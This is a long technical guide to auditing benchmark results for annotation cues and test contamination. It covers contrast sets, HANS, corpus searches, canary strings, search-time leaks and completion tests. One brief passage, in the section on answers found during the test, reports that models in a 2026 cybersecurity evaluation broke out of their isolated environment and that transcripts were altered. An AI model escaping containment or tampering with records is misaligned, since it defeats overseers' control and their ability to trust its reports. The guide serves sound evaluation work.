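Such success is neither test-set contamination nor an annotation artifact, since it can occur even if the models never saw the benchmark and its writers left no telltale words. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) likewise says that the effect resembles that of a hypothesis-only baseline but comes from pretraining rather than from how people built the dataset. A classifier trained from scratch on the hypotheses has far less of this knowledge, which is another reason to run one alongside the prompted model.

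McKenna and colleagues also replaced names with placeholders, so that "India exports rice" became "location X exports food Y". The gap between the two groups of items shrank from 74 points to 48 for GPT-3.5, and from 57 to 18 for LLaMA-65B. An auditor can make the same replacement in a hypothesis-only test, since it keeps cues such as "not" but removes the names that memory depends on. If the score stays about the same, the model is more likely to be using a cue. If it drops, the model was probably relying on memory. That could be memory of facts or of the test items, and the auditor needs fresh items from the same source to find out which.

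## Editing items so that the correct answer changes

A partial-input baseline can reveal a cue in a benchmark, but not whether a model relies on that cue when given the whole item. To test this, an auditor can change the part of the item that should decide the answer and leave the cue in place. A model that relies on the cue will repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

### Making and scoring a contrast set

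Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that benchmark makers routinely edit test items in this way. The makers first list the skills their benchmark should test, then take items from the test split and edit each one by hand with those skills in mind, usually so that the correct answer changes. For example, a benchmark on the order of events has a sentence about an astronaut whose career followed a normal progression "once" NASA had picked her. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. The original item and its edited versions form a group.

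An edit should be small so that any cue in the untouched text stays as it was. There is no formula for how small, and Gardner and colleagues leave this to the editors, who should know the benchmark well and ideally be its makers rather than crowd workers. On most benchmarks an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits.

Someone also has to check the new label. On PERSPECTRUM, which asks whether a statement supports or opposes a claim, one person negated each claim and two others judged the result. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, one person wrote the edits and another verified them.

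The main score is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every item right, including the original. It can't be calculated from the separate accuracies on original and edited items. If a model gets 80% of the originals and 70% of the edited items right, with one edit per original, its consistency could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Consistency also depends on group size. On yes/no questions, guessing gives 25% with two items per group and 1.6% with six, so auditors should not compare consistency between benchmarks with different group sizes.

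### The 2020 results

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten benchmarks and tested a model at or near the best of its time on each one. Scores in the table are percentages, though the measure varies by benchmark. The last column gives human scores on original and edited items, where the researchers collected them.

| Benchmark | Task | Original | Edited | Consistency | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
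| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3, 93.9 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | |
| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5, 90.3 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | |
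| Quoref | Whom or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2, 88.4 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0, 73.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often do things happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | |

The models lost between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The human testers lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points. They were the researchers themselves, working on items that someone else had edited.

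The parsing result (UD English) shows what consistency adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing between two plausible words. The three scores in the table imply that it got exactly one version right in 76% of pairs. A parser that mostly ignores the edited words would produce this pattern, and Gardner and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

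A good score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a bad one, because editors can't cover every change that would alter an answer. A model may answer the edited items correctly and still depend on a cue that none of the edits tested.

### Why a hypothesis-only model scores zero

An SNLI item has the premise "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" and the hypothesis "He is fishing." The label is neutral, since he may or may not be fishing. If an editor adds to the premise that the man has only a camera with him, the label becomes contradiction.

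A hypothesis-only model receives "He is fishing" both before and after the edit, so it gives the same answer each time. "Neutral" is correct only for the original item, "contradiction" is correct only for the edited item, and "entailment" is wrong for both. In general, let f(h) be the model's answer to hypothesis h, and let y and y′ be the labels before and after the edit. Getting both items right would require f(h) = y and f(h) = y′, which is impossible when y and y′ differ. The model's consistency is therefore zero, however well it scores on the original test set.

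The same holds for a choices-only model if the editor changes the question and leaves the options alone.

The argument has three conditions. The edit must change the label, and some of the MATRES edits only changed the order in which a sentence mentions two events. The edit must also be in the part the model ignores. The model must also be deterministic, because one that picks at random between the two labels, with probabilities p and 1 − p, gets both items right with probability p(1 − p), which reaches 25% when p is 0.5. Auditors should therefore score the model's most probable answer rather than a random sample.

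A model that only sometimes uses cues will score above zero. Low consistency on premise edits is a reason to suspect that a model neglects the premise, but the score does not convert directly into an artifact effect in percentage points.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, made similar edits, but to create training data in which the old cues no longer predict the label. They hired crowd workers to revise 2,500 SNLI items. For each item, the workers rewrote the premise to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the hypothesis, avoiding unnecessary changes. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

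The revised premises allow a direct test of the zero-consistency argument. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI got 69.0% of the original items right. Its answer stays the same when only the premise changes, so it must get both premise revisions of those items wrong. For each of the remaining 31.0%, its answer matches the new label of exactly one of the two revisions. Its accuracy on revised premises should therefore be about 15.5%, and Kaushik and colleagues measured 15.4%. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34.6%.

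When the workers revised the hypotheses instead, the same classifier scored 53.2%. Its input included those edits, and the cues often changed along with the label. In one item, a worker turned the contradiction "The man has no glasses" into the entailment "The man wears glasses", which removed the cue "no". An auditor who suspects a hypothesis cue should therefore edit premises.

BERT, a pretrained language model, was given both the premise and the hypothesis. After training on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4% on the original items, 74.3% on revised hypotheses and 54.3% on revised premises. A model with BERT's original score that ignored premises would have got less than 5% of the revised premises right, so BERT clearly used them. The 36-point drop on revised premises doesn't come entirely from cues either. Another BERT model, trained on a mix of original and revised items, still scored lower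 on revised premises (64.6%) than on the originals (73.5%), which suggests that the revised items are somewhat harder or noisier. The RoBERTa model that Srikanth and Rudinger tested mostly did better on edited premises, so the size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on the model and on who writes the edits.

Kaushik and colleagues' revisions worked as intended when used as training data. With the same number of training items, mixing revised items with original ones raised BERT's score on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6%, but lowered its score on original items from 77.8% to 73.5%.

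### Challenge sets built against one heuristic

A contrast set starts from existing items, whereas a challenge set can start from a guess about what models do wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. MultiNLI's training split would teach this habit, since it has 2,158 items that support it and only 261 that contradict it. They built a set called HANS to test three versions of the heuristic:

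- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

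For each version they wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 items from each. They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four models were almost always right when the answer was "entailment". When it was not, the models mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT scored 0% on items that only swapped the subject and object, such as a doctor seeing a lawyer and a lawyer seeing a doctor.

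Difficulty does not explain this pattern. Crowd workers averaged only 76% on a sample of HANS, against 92% on MultiNLI in another study, but they did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS identifies the cue more precisely than a contrast set does, because its items are built to make one named heuristic fail. It also tests for word overlap, which hypothesis-only baselines miss, but it cannot detect heuristics that nobody suspected. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items from the same templates to the training data, most of the failures disappeared. HANS has been public since 2019, so a high score from a current model may partly reflect training on its templates. The ten contrast sets are also public, so the same caution applies to them.

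### Results on models from 2025

The models of 2019 and 2020 learned each task from the benchmark's training split, so they learned its cues directly. Later models learn mostly from general text, but in 2025 many of them still answered incorrectly after small edits to the items.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words or numbers in each to make the answer obvious. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. The answer is no, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the answer is yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

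All ten models did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. Because the edits make the puzzles easier, added difficulty can't explain the drop, as it might with ordinary contrast sets.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, found larger drops on 158 pairs of simple problems in Chinese. In one pair, two cars drive towards each other and the question is when they will meet. In the edited version, they drive away from each other and never meet. The average drop across 25 model configurations was 52 points, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others on the original problems but hardly better on the edited ones.

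Some of the models may have treated the edit as a misprint and answered the original question. Yan and colleagues checked this by telling the models that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. The average drop shrank only to 47 points, although o1's score on edited problems rose from 30% to 41%. Another complication is that 32 of the edited problems have no solution, and DeepSeek-R1 recognised fewer than 10% of these. Even among the solvable edited problems, it answered only 26% to 28% correctly.

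All of these models are more than a year old. Newer models generally did better on the edited puzzles in the study by Malek and colleagues, so the figures don't show how a current model would score.

### How edits can mislead

The simplest problem is that an edit may make an item harder. On Quoref, humans lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so added difficulty could account for nearly half of the model's drop. The model's score fell most on DROP, where no human scores are available for comparison. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, 38% added a reasoning step. But the model scored higher on those (67.5) than on edits that reversed part of a question's meaning (53.2) or the order of events (47.3), so the extra steps are probably not the main cause. An auditor should have people answer both versions of enough items to estimate human accuracy precisely. With 100 items and 90% accuracy, the standard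 error of a human score is 3 points.

Editing can also leave patterns that a model can detect. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the SNLI revisions, it did little or no better than always giving the most common answer. Recognising an edit doesn't by itself reveal the new label, but on a two-label task a model could infer the original label from the old cues and give the opposite answer when it detects signs of editing. It could then get both versions right without understanding either. This is mainly a risk for models trained on edited items.

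The choice of editor also affects how far accuracy drops. Gardner and colleagues had researchers edit the same film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had given to crowd workers. BERT's accuracy dropped 9.6 points on the researchers' edits, while another BERT model with nearly the same accuracy on the original reviews dropped only 4.9 points on the crowd workers' edits.

Selecting items that a model already answers correctly can create a spurious drop in its score. Suppose a model scores 80% on both original and edited items, and an auditor keeps only the items whose originals the model answered correctly. The original score rises to 100%, but if errors on the two versions are unrelated, the edited score stays at 80%. The resulting 20-point drop comes entirely from the selection. Yan and colleagues selected originals that leading models handle well, so their average drop of 52 points is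 probably somewhat too high, though selection alone could hardly produce a gap of that size.

Keeping only the edits that a model fails also biases the comparison, because it lowers the model's score on the edited items. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise against consulting a model while editing, except in a few early trials to decide which skills to focus on. It is safest to draw the originals at random, write the edits without looking at any model's answers, and keep every edit whose new label passes the check.

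### When the model remembers the original

A model that has memorized a test item may also give the old answer after an edit. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses this to look for memorization in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Some models answered correctly before writing out any reasoning, because they had either worked out the answer internally or remembered it.

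An auditor can begin by counting how many errors on edited items repeat the original answer, then comparing that count with the number expected by chance. If wrong answers were spread evenly, half would match the original label in three-label NLI, and a third would match the original option in a four-option question. Few would match by chance if the model has to write a number, so open-ended items are the most informative. With only two labels, every error repeats the original answer, so the count is uninformative.

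A count well above the baseline still does not prove that a model remembers the test items. Kaushik and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only classifier that had learned only from SNLI's training split, so it had no test items to remember. Yet by the arithmetic above, about 82% of its errors on revised premises repeat the original label, compared with a baseline of 50%. The classifier was responding to the same cue in the unchanged hypothesis.

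The auditor therefore needs to make the same kinds of edits to new items that the model cannot have seen, ideally with the same editors, and compare how often the model repeats the original answer in each set. Suppose it does so on 48 of 200 edited test items and 24 of 200 edited new items. The difference is 12 percentage points, or about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two sets match in difficulty and contain the same cues, memorization is the most likely explanation.

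Malek and colleagues came close to running this check. Human judges read each model's solutions to the easy puzzles and looked for material from the original puzzles. Of o1's 39 wrong solutions, 22 reproduced the original solution almost exactly, as did 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36. Counting only final answers would miss some cases. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered "yes", but only after working through the original's proof and finding that it no longer ruled out the outcome.

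They then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic, replacing the chameleons with football fans who change teams. If a model fails the edited puzzle because its wording triggers recall of the famous original, it should do better on the rewritten one. The table gives the percentage correct for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Edited puzzle | Edited puzzle in a new setting |
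|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models scored higher in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. With 64 puzzles, a 5-point gain is only about three puzzles, but gains in all nine models are hard to attribute to chance. Malek and colleagues conclude that memory of the originals caused at least some of the failures. The gains may understate the effect of memory, because a model could still recognise the chameleon puzzle when it is retold with football fans.

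These puzzles appear all over the web, so memorizing them is not evidence that a model trained on any benchmark's test split. A low rate of repeating the original answers doesn't rule out contamination either, because a model may have memorized an item and still derive the new answer from the changed wording.

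## Searching the training data and checking canary strings

Wrong answers on edited items can suggest that a model remembers a benchmark, but a copy of the test items in its training data would be more direct evidence. An auditor who has the data can search for a copy. Without the data, the auditor has to rely on dates, developers' accounts of their own filtering, and canary strings, which are unique codes that benchmark makers put in their files.

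### Searching a corpus

The usual search looks for long runs of text that a test item and a training document have in common. It takes four steps:

1. Convert the items and the training text to lower case and strip out punctuation, so that formatting doesn't hide a match.
2. Choose how long a shared run must be. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI looked for 13 consecutive words (a 13-gram). For GPT-4 in 2023, it removed all spaces and symbols, drew three random 50-character strings from each item, and counted a match if any of them appeared in a training document.
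3. Index the training text and look up the runs.
4. Record whether each match covers only the question or the answer as well. OpenAI's search for GPT-4 ignored the answers, so a match did not show whether the model had seen them.

The size of the corpus is no longer much of an obstacle to searching it. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) indexed a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (roughly, words), and 95% of its exact searches took less than 0.34 milliseconds.

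The choice of length can change the verdict, as with the bamboo-sticks item. Its premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", has 13 words. Suppose an auditor searches for it in four training texts, the last two of which are invented for this example.

| Training text | 8 words | 13 words | 50 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The SNLI test file, with hypotheses and labels | Match | Match | Match |
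| The Flickr caption on its own | Match | Match | Match |
| A forum post that quotes the whole item but has "is talking" instead of "talking" | Match | No match | No match |
| A novel with the sentence "He was talking to two men on a loading dock when it began to rain" | Match | No match | No match |

If the auditor searched for matching runs of at least 13 words or 50 characters, they would miss the forum post, which contains the test item and its label. Lowering the minimum to eight words would find the post but also flag the novel. No length separates the two, because the longest run each shares with the premise is the same eight words. The best approach is therefore to search for short runs and read a sample of the matches.

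The top two rows show why the auditor should record what matched. The caption and the test file give the same result, but only the test file contains the answers. The auditor should also search for the hypothesis. It has only 11 words, so a 13-word search will miss it unless the auditor matches short texts whole.

Finding a test item and its answer in the training data still doesn't show that they raised the model's score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. The search was limited to items with distinctive answers, since an answer like "3" would match almost anywhere, and it found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Yet when 100 items were rewritten to have different answers, the model scored higher on them than on the originals.

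### Paraphrase and translation

A 13-gram search misses a test item if one word in every 13 has been changed. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (2023) reports contaminated items that this kind of search had missed. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 after training on reworded test items that n-gram filters don't catch.

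Yoneda and colleagues built their tool partly to deal with this. It represents words as vectors, so it can also find passages with replaced, added or dropped words. It found contamination that existing tools had missed. It would probably catch the forum post, because adding a common word like "is" barely lowers the similarity score. But a more tolerant search also returns more false matches. The tool gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62 out of 1, although a question about who won gold has a different answer from one about who won bronze. It also relies on the words being in roughly the same order, so it can miss a loose paraphrase, and filters in general catch few semantic duplicates.

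Translation removes almost all the shared wording, so an English n-gram search would find next to nothing in Arabic translations of test items. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions, with and without Arabic translations of MMLU's test items, then tested them in English. All four scored higher with the translations. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma 3 1B from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%.

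The researchers fine-tuned the models directly on the items, so these gains can't be used to estimate the effect of a stray translation on the web. Gemma also started below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may come from practice with the answer format. Still, an auditor who searches only in English can't rule out contamination.

### Comparing release dates with training cutoffs

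The simplest check without the corpus is to compare dates. Developers often state a training cutoff, the date after which they stopped collecting training text. A model can't have trained on an item written after that date. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on March 21 and 22, after Claude Mythos Preview's cutoff, so memory of its six problems can't explain the 97.6% score that Anthropic reports.

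The reverse inference is much weaker, because a benchmark that was online before the cutoff may or may not be in the training data. Comparing scores on problems published before and after the cutoff can help. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, did this for GPT models, using programming and mathematics problems published over several years. If contamination inflates scores, they should drop suddenly at the cutoff. A gradual decline might only mean that newer problems are harder.

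A model's stated training cutoff may apply only to the main body of training text, and the developer may have fine-tuned the model on newer material. Outsiders also can't verify the cutoff. The model's release date is safer to use because it is public. In *MIRAGE*, for example, the X-ray model came out a year before the benchmark.

New items can also be based on old material. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark written from published case reports, which may be in a model's training data. Such overlap falls outside the narrower definition of contamination, but it can still let a model answer from memory.

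### What developers report about their filtering

Some developers describe how they remove test items from their training data. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic used three filters. The first removed documents containing at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, the second removed those in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a benchmark, and the third removed those with known canary strings. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand and found little contamination for many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

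These thresholds can let test data through. A page with four test questions and their answers would pass the first filter. The 20-token filter's result depends on where the changes fall. A 200-token item contains 181 sequences of 20 tokens, and changing one token in the middle leaves 161 of them (89%) intact, while changing every twentieth token leaves none.

Some items did get through. One example Anthropic gives is a question about random sets of divisors of 2025 from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Opus 4.5 arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and had to add its numerator and denominator, which makes 60,671. Instead it wrote 237, the correct answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization.

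The transcript alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model may have worked out the answer, 237, without writing the steps down. Just before a mistaken subtraction, it had counted 27,904 sets out of 32,768. That fraction reduces to 109/128, and 109 plus 128 is 237. The stronger evidence comes from the training data, where Anthropic later found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers that its filters had missed.

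A developer's statement is therefore useful if it gives the rules and reports what got through, but outsiders still have to take it on trust. Most statements also cover only some of the ways answers can leak. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents: 21 releases from seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers. None covered all five leakage routes in the study's taxonomy. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the audit's more detailed figures are less reliable.

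### How a canary string works

Canary strings became common after BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. Its makers put the same canary string, a long hexadecimal code, in all its files and asked developers not to train on any document containing it.

Unlike text matching, filtering for the code lets a developer exclude thousands of test items from the training data with a single search, without needing to know about the benchmark. Many later benchmarks include BIG-bench's code in their own longer strings, so filtering for it removes them too.

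But the filter works only if developers use it and the code stays with the items. Someone who quotes a single question in a blog post will usually leave the code out, and someone who translates the items or converts the files to another format may do the same. Anthropic suggests that researchers also add canary strings to model-written answers to benchmark questions, since some of the AIME material it missed consisted of such answers.

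An auditor can also ask the model to produce the code. The BIG-bench code has 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so a model that gets it right has not guessed. The model must not have web search during the test, or it may look the code up.

### Which models have reproduced the BIG-bench canary

GPT-4 is the best-documented case. Roberts and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report that BIG-bench had leaked into the model's training data. A blog note, jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), relays a test in which GPT-4-base, the version before OpenAI trained it as an assistant, reproduced the canary string. The model also recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tried, including one on simple arithmetic. The recalled code is better evidence than the string alone because it shows that the model had trained on some of the benchmark's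 files or copies of them. The test didn't measure whether any score had risen, so it doesn't support the note's conclusion that training on test data explains why language models do so well on benchmarks.

The same note lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that reproduce the string. A forum user then tested Llama 3.1 405B. On Meta's site, the model ran a web search, so the user switched to a site that appeared to offer no tools. The user asked what a canary string was, then whether the model knew BIG-bench's, and then asked for the string itself, which the model gave correctly.

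Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported two later cases, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and listed Claude 3 Opus among the earlier ones. The result for Opus 4.5 is odd, because Anthropic names the BIG-bench canary among the strings it filters out. The filter may have missed a document that contained the string in an unusual format. Anthropic says formatting differences let some benchmark documents through, but it hasn't linked this to the canary.

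Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* (2025) reports that Dave Orr of Google confirmed that the company searches its training data for the text of benchmark items and does not filter for the canary string. Orr considers text search the stronger method because it removes copied questions even when no canary is attached, though he would prefer to use both.

Blair replied that text matching is the weaker method, because it leaves in material that a developer would want to remove but can't easily find without the string. Both are partly right, since text matching catches questions quoted without their canary, while the canary catches reworded items and benchmarks the developer has never heard of. A developer who cares about clean scores therefore has good reason to use both methods, as Mowshowitz also recommends.

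### What a reproduced canary shows

A model that reproduces the canary has trained on at least one document that contained it. That document could be a BIG-bench file, a blog post about canary strings with no test items in it, or part of another benchmark that borrowed the code. Because Google doesn't filter for the string, Gemini 3 Pro would probably be able to reproduce it even if Google had removed every BIG-bench item from the training data.

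The result is better evidence about the developer's filtering. If a developer says it removes all documents containing the canary string and the model can still reproduce the string, the filter has failed at least once. That failure is a reason to look for the benchmark items themselves, by searching the corpus or testing whether the model can complete them. It does not measure the exposure effect, which may be zero.

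A model's failure to reproduce the canary string is weak evidence that it didn't train on the benchmark. It may have trained on the files without memorizing the string, or on copies that lacked it. The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. When the user who tested Llama asked GPT-4o mini about "BIG-BENCH", it described a benchmark that doesn't exist, but it usually recognized "BIG-bench".

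Neither result says anything about annotation artifacts, since a model can learn a cue without seeing any test items.

### Answers found during the test

Filters and training cutoffs don't protect a benchmark when the model can search the web during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: the search returns links to the benchmark or to sites that host test questions, the model opens a page with the question or its source but no answer, or the model opens a page with both the question and the answer.

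They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web in several rounds, on six sets of medical questions. Another language model judged whether the pages the agent opened leaked the answer. This judge caught 83% of the leaks on the one set where the researchers measured its detection rate. The table gives the share of questions with a leak, and the agent's scores with and without web search.

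| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found (%) | Score without search (%) | Score with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |

Most of the benefit of search does not seem to come from finding the answers. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, but the agent found the answer to fewer than 1% of the questions. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 97.5% on questions where it found links and an answer page, and 84.4% where it found only links. If the two groups of questions were equally difficult and the 13-point advantage applied to every question with a leaked answer, leaks would account for about 3 of the 15 points search added.

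Wang and colleagues conclude that search-time contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, but their evidence for this figure is weak. The figure matches the gap on Humanity's Last Exam between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on the 77 with no sign of a leak (20.8%). With only 77 questions, the second score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The agent found the answers to only three questions, which could add at most 2 points to its overall score.

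Agents differ greatly in how often they find answers. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for under 3% of the full set. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that whoever reports a score should record this kind of contamination for each run, since a benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance.

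To block such answers on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic barred Claude Mythos Preview from websites known to discuss the benchmark. Another Claude model then read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had retrieved an answer from such a source, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. The transcript check is needed because a blocklist covers only pages that someone has already found. Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools and 56.8% without.

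A stricter method is to replace the open web with a fixed collection of documents. BrowseComp-Plus does this for BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, using about 100,000 documents that people have checked. Even then, a model may know some answers from training. Claude Mythos Preview scored 24.0% on BrowseComp with no tools and no separate reasoning stage, and 86.9% with both. In some of the longer responses it reasoned to an answer, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% on shorter responses a better upper bound on memorization.

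Cutting off network access also keeps models from finding answers online, but the test environment may contain the answers. In programming benchmarks, a project's version history can include the correct fix. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when models in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key, but investigators found that the transcripts had been altered, so reading them would not have been a reliable check.

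## Testing whether the model remembers the items

Few auditors can search a model's training data, and if a model reproduces a canary string, that shows only that some document containing the string was in the data. Auditors can instead test whether the model remembers the items themselves. The tests they can run depend on their access to the model. If they can see only its text output, they can ask it to complete an item, supply a missing option or recite a solution. If they can also see the probability of each token, they can use several statistical tests. If they have the model's weights, they can examine its internal activity.

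### Completing an item from its opening words

In a completion test, the auditor cuts each item off partway, gives the model the first part and compares its continuation with the real ending. The prompt should be plain text without chat formatting, because a chat model may answer the fragment instead of continuing it. The auditor should use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so that repeating the test gives the same result.

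Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* to explain why training with random rewards had raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. The result was strange because random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, and they did little for a Llama model of similar size. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already memorized the problems.

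One problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, then solved it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question, about divisors. Many questions could start with those words, so Qwen's continuation is hard to explain without memorization.

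The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench, another set of mathematics problems, were released after both models.

| Problems | Model | 40% shown | 60% shown | 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.2 | 54.6 | 65.8 |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 | 20.0 | 56.7 |
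| AIME 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| LiveMathBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

Wu and colleagues also checked whether each model's continuation contained the correct answer. When the models were shown 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen's continuation contained the answer for 53.6% of problems and Llama's for 2.4%. On the newer LiveMathBench, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama. A model can't use mathematical skill to restore the missing part of a question, so the contrast between old and new problems is strong evidence that Qwen had trained on MATH-500.

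The last column is less reassuring because, with 80% of the problem shown, both models exactly completed some problems written after the models were released.

### How often the completion test errs

In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured these errors by testing seven open models on MATH-500 and on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. He assumed the models had not seen the AIME problems, but three of them came out after the 2025 contest. He therefore also reports results for the 2026 problems alone, which none of the models can have seen.

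Besides exact match, Anand used ROUGE-L, a looser measure common in completion tests. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. When the auditor trims the continuation to the length of the real ending, ROUGE-L is the number of words in that sequence divided by the number of words in the ending. Anand flagged a problem as memorized if the score was at least 0.75.

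The test flagged problems much more often when fewer words were left to complete. With 60% of each problem shown, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most 8 words left, but on only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Short endings are easier to predict, and they need fewer correct words to reach the 0.75 threshold. A four-word ending needs three, while a 25-word ending needs 19. In the problem about 2²⁴, showing 80% leaves only "a perfect nth power?", which a model could guess from the rest. Showing 60% leaves at most 8 words in 36% of MATH-500 problems, and showing 80% does so in 73%.

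When the model was shown 40% or 60% of each AIME problem, exact match produced no false positives, while ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% at 60%. With 80% shown, exact match flagged 8.6% and ROUGE-L 13.1%. On the 2026 problems alone, exact match still flagged 6.2%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and at 80% that request may be all that is left to complete.

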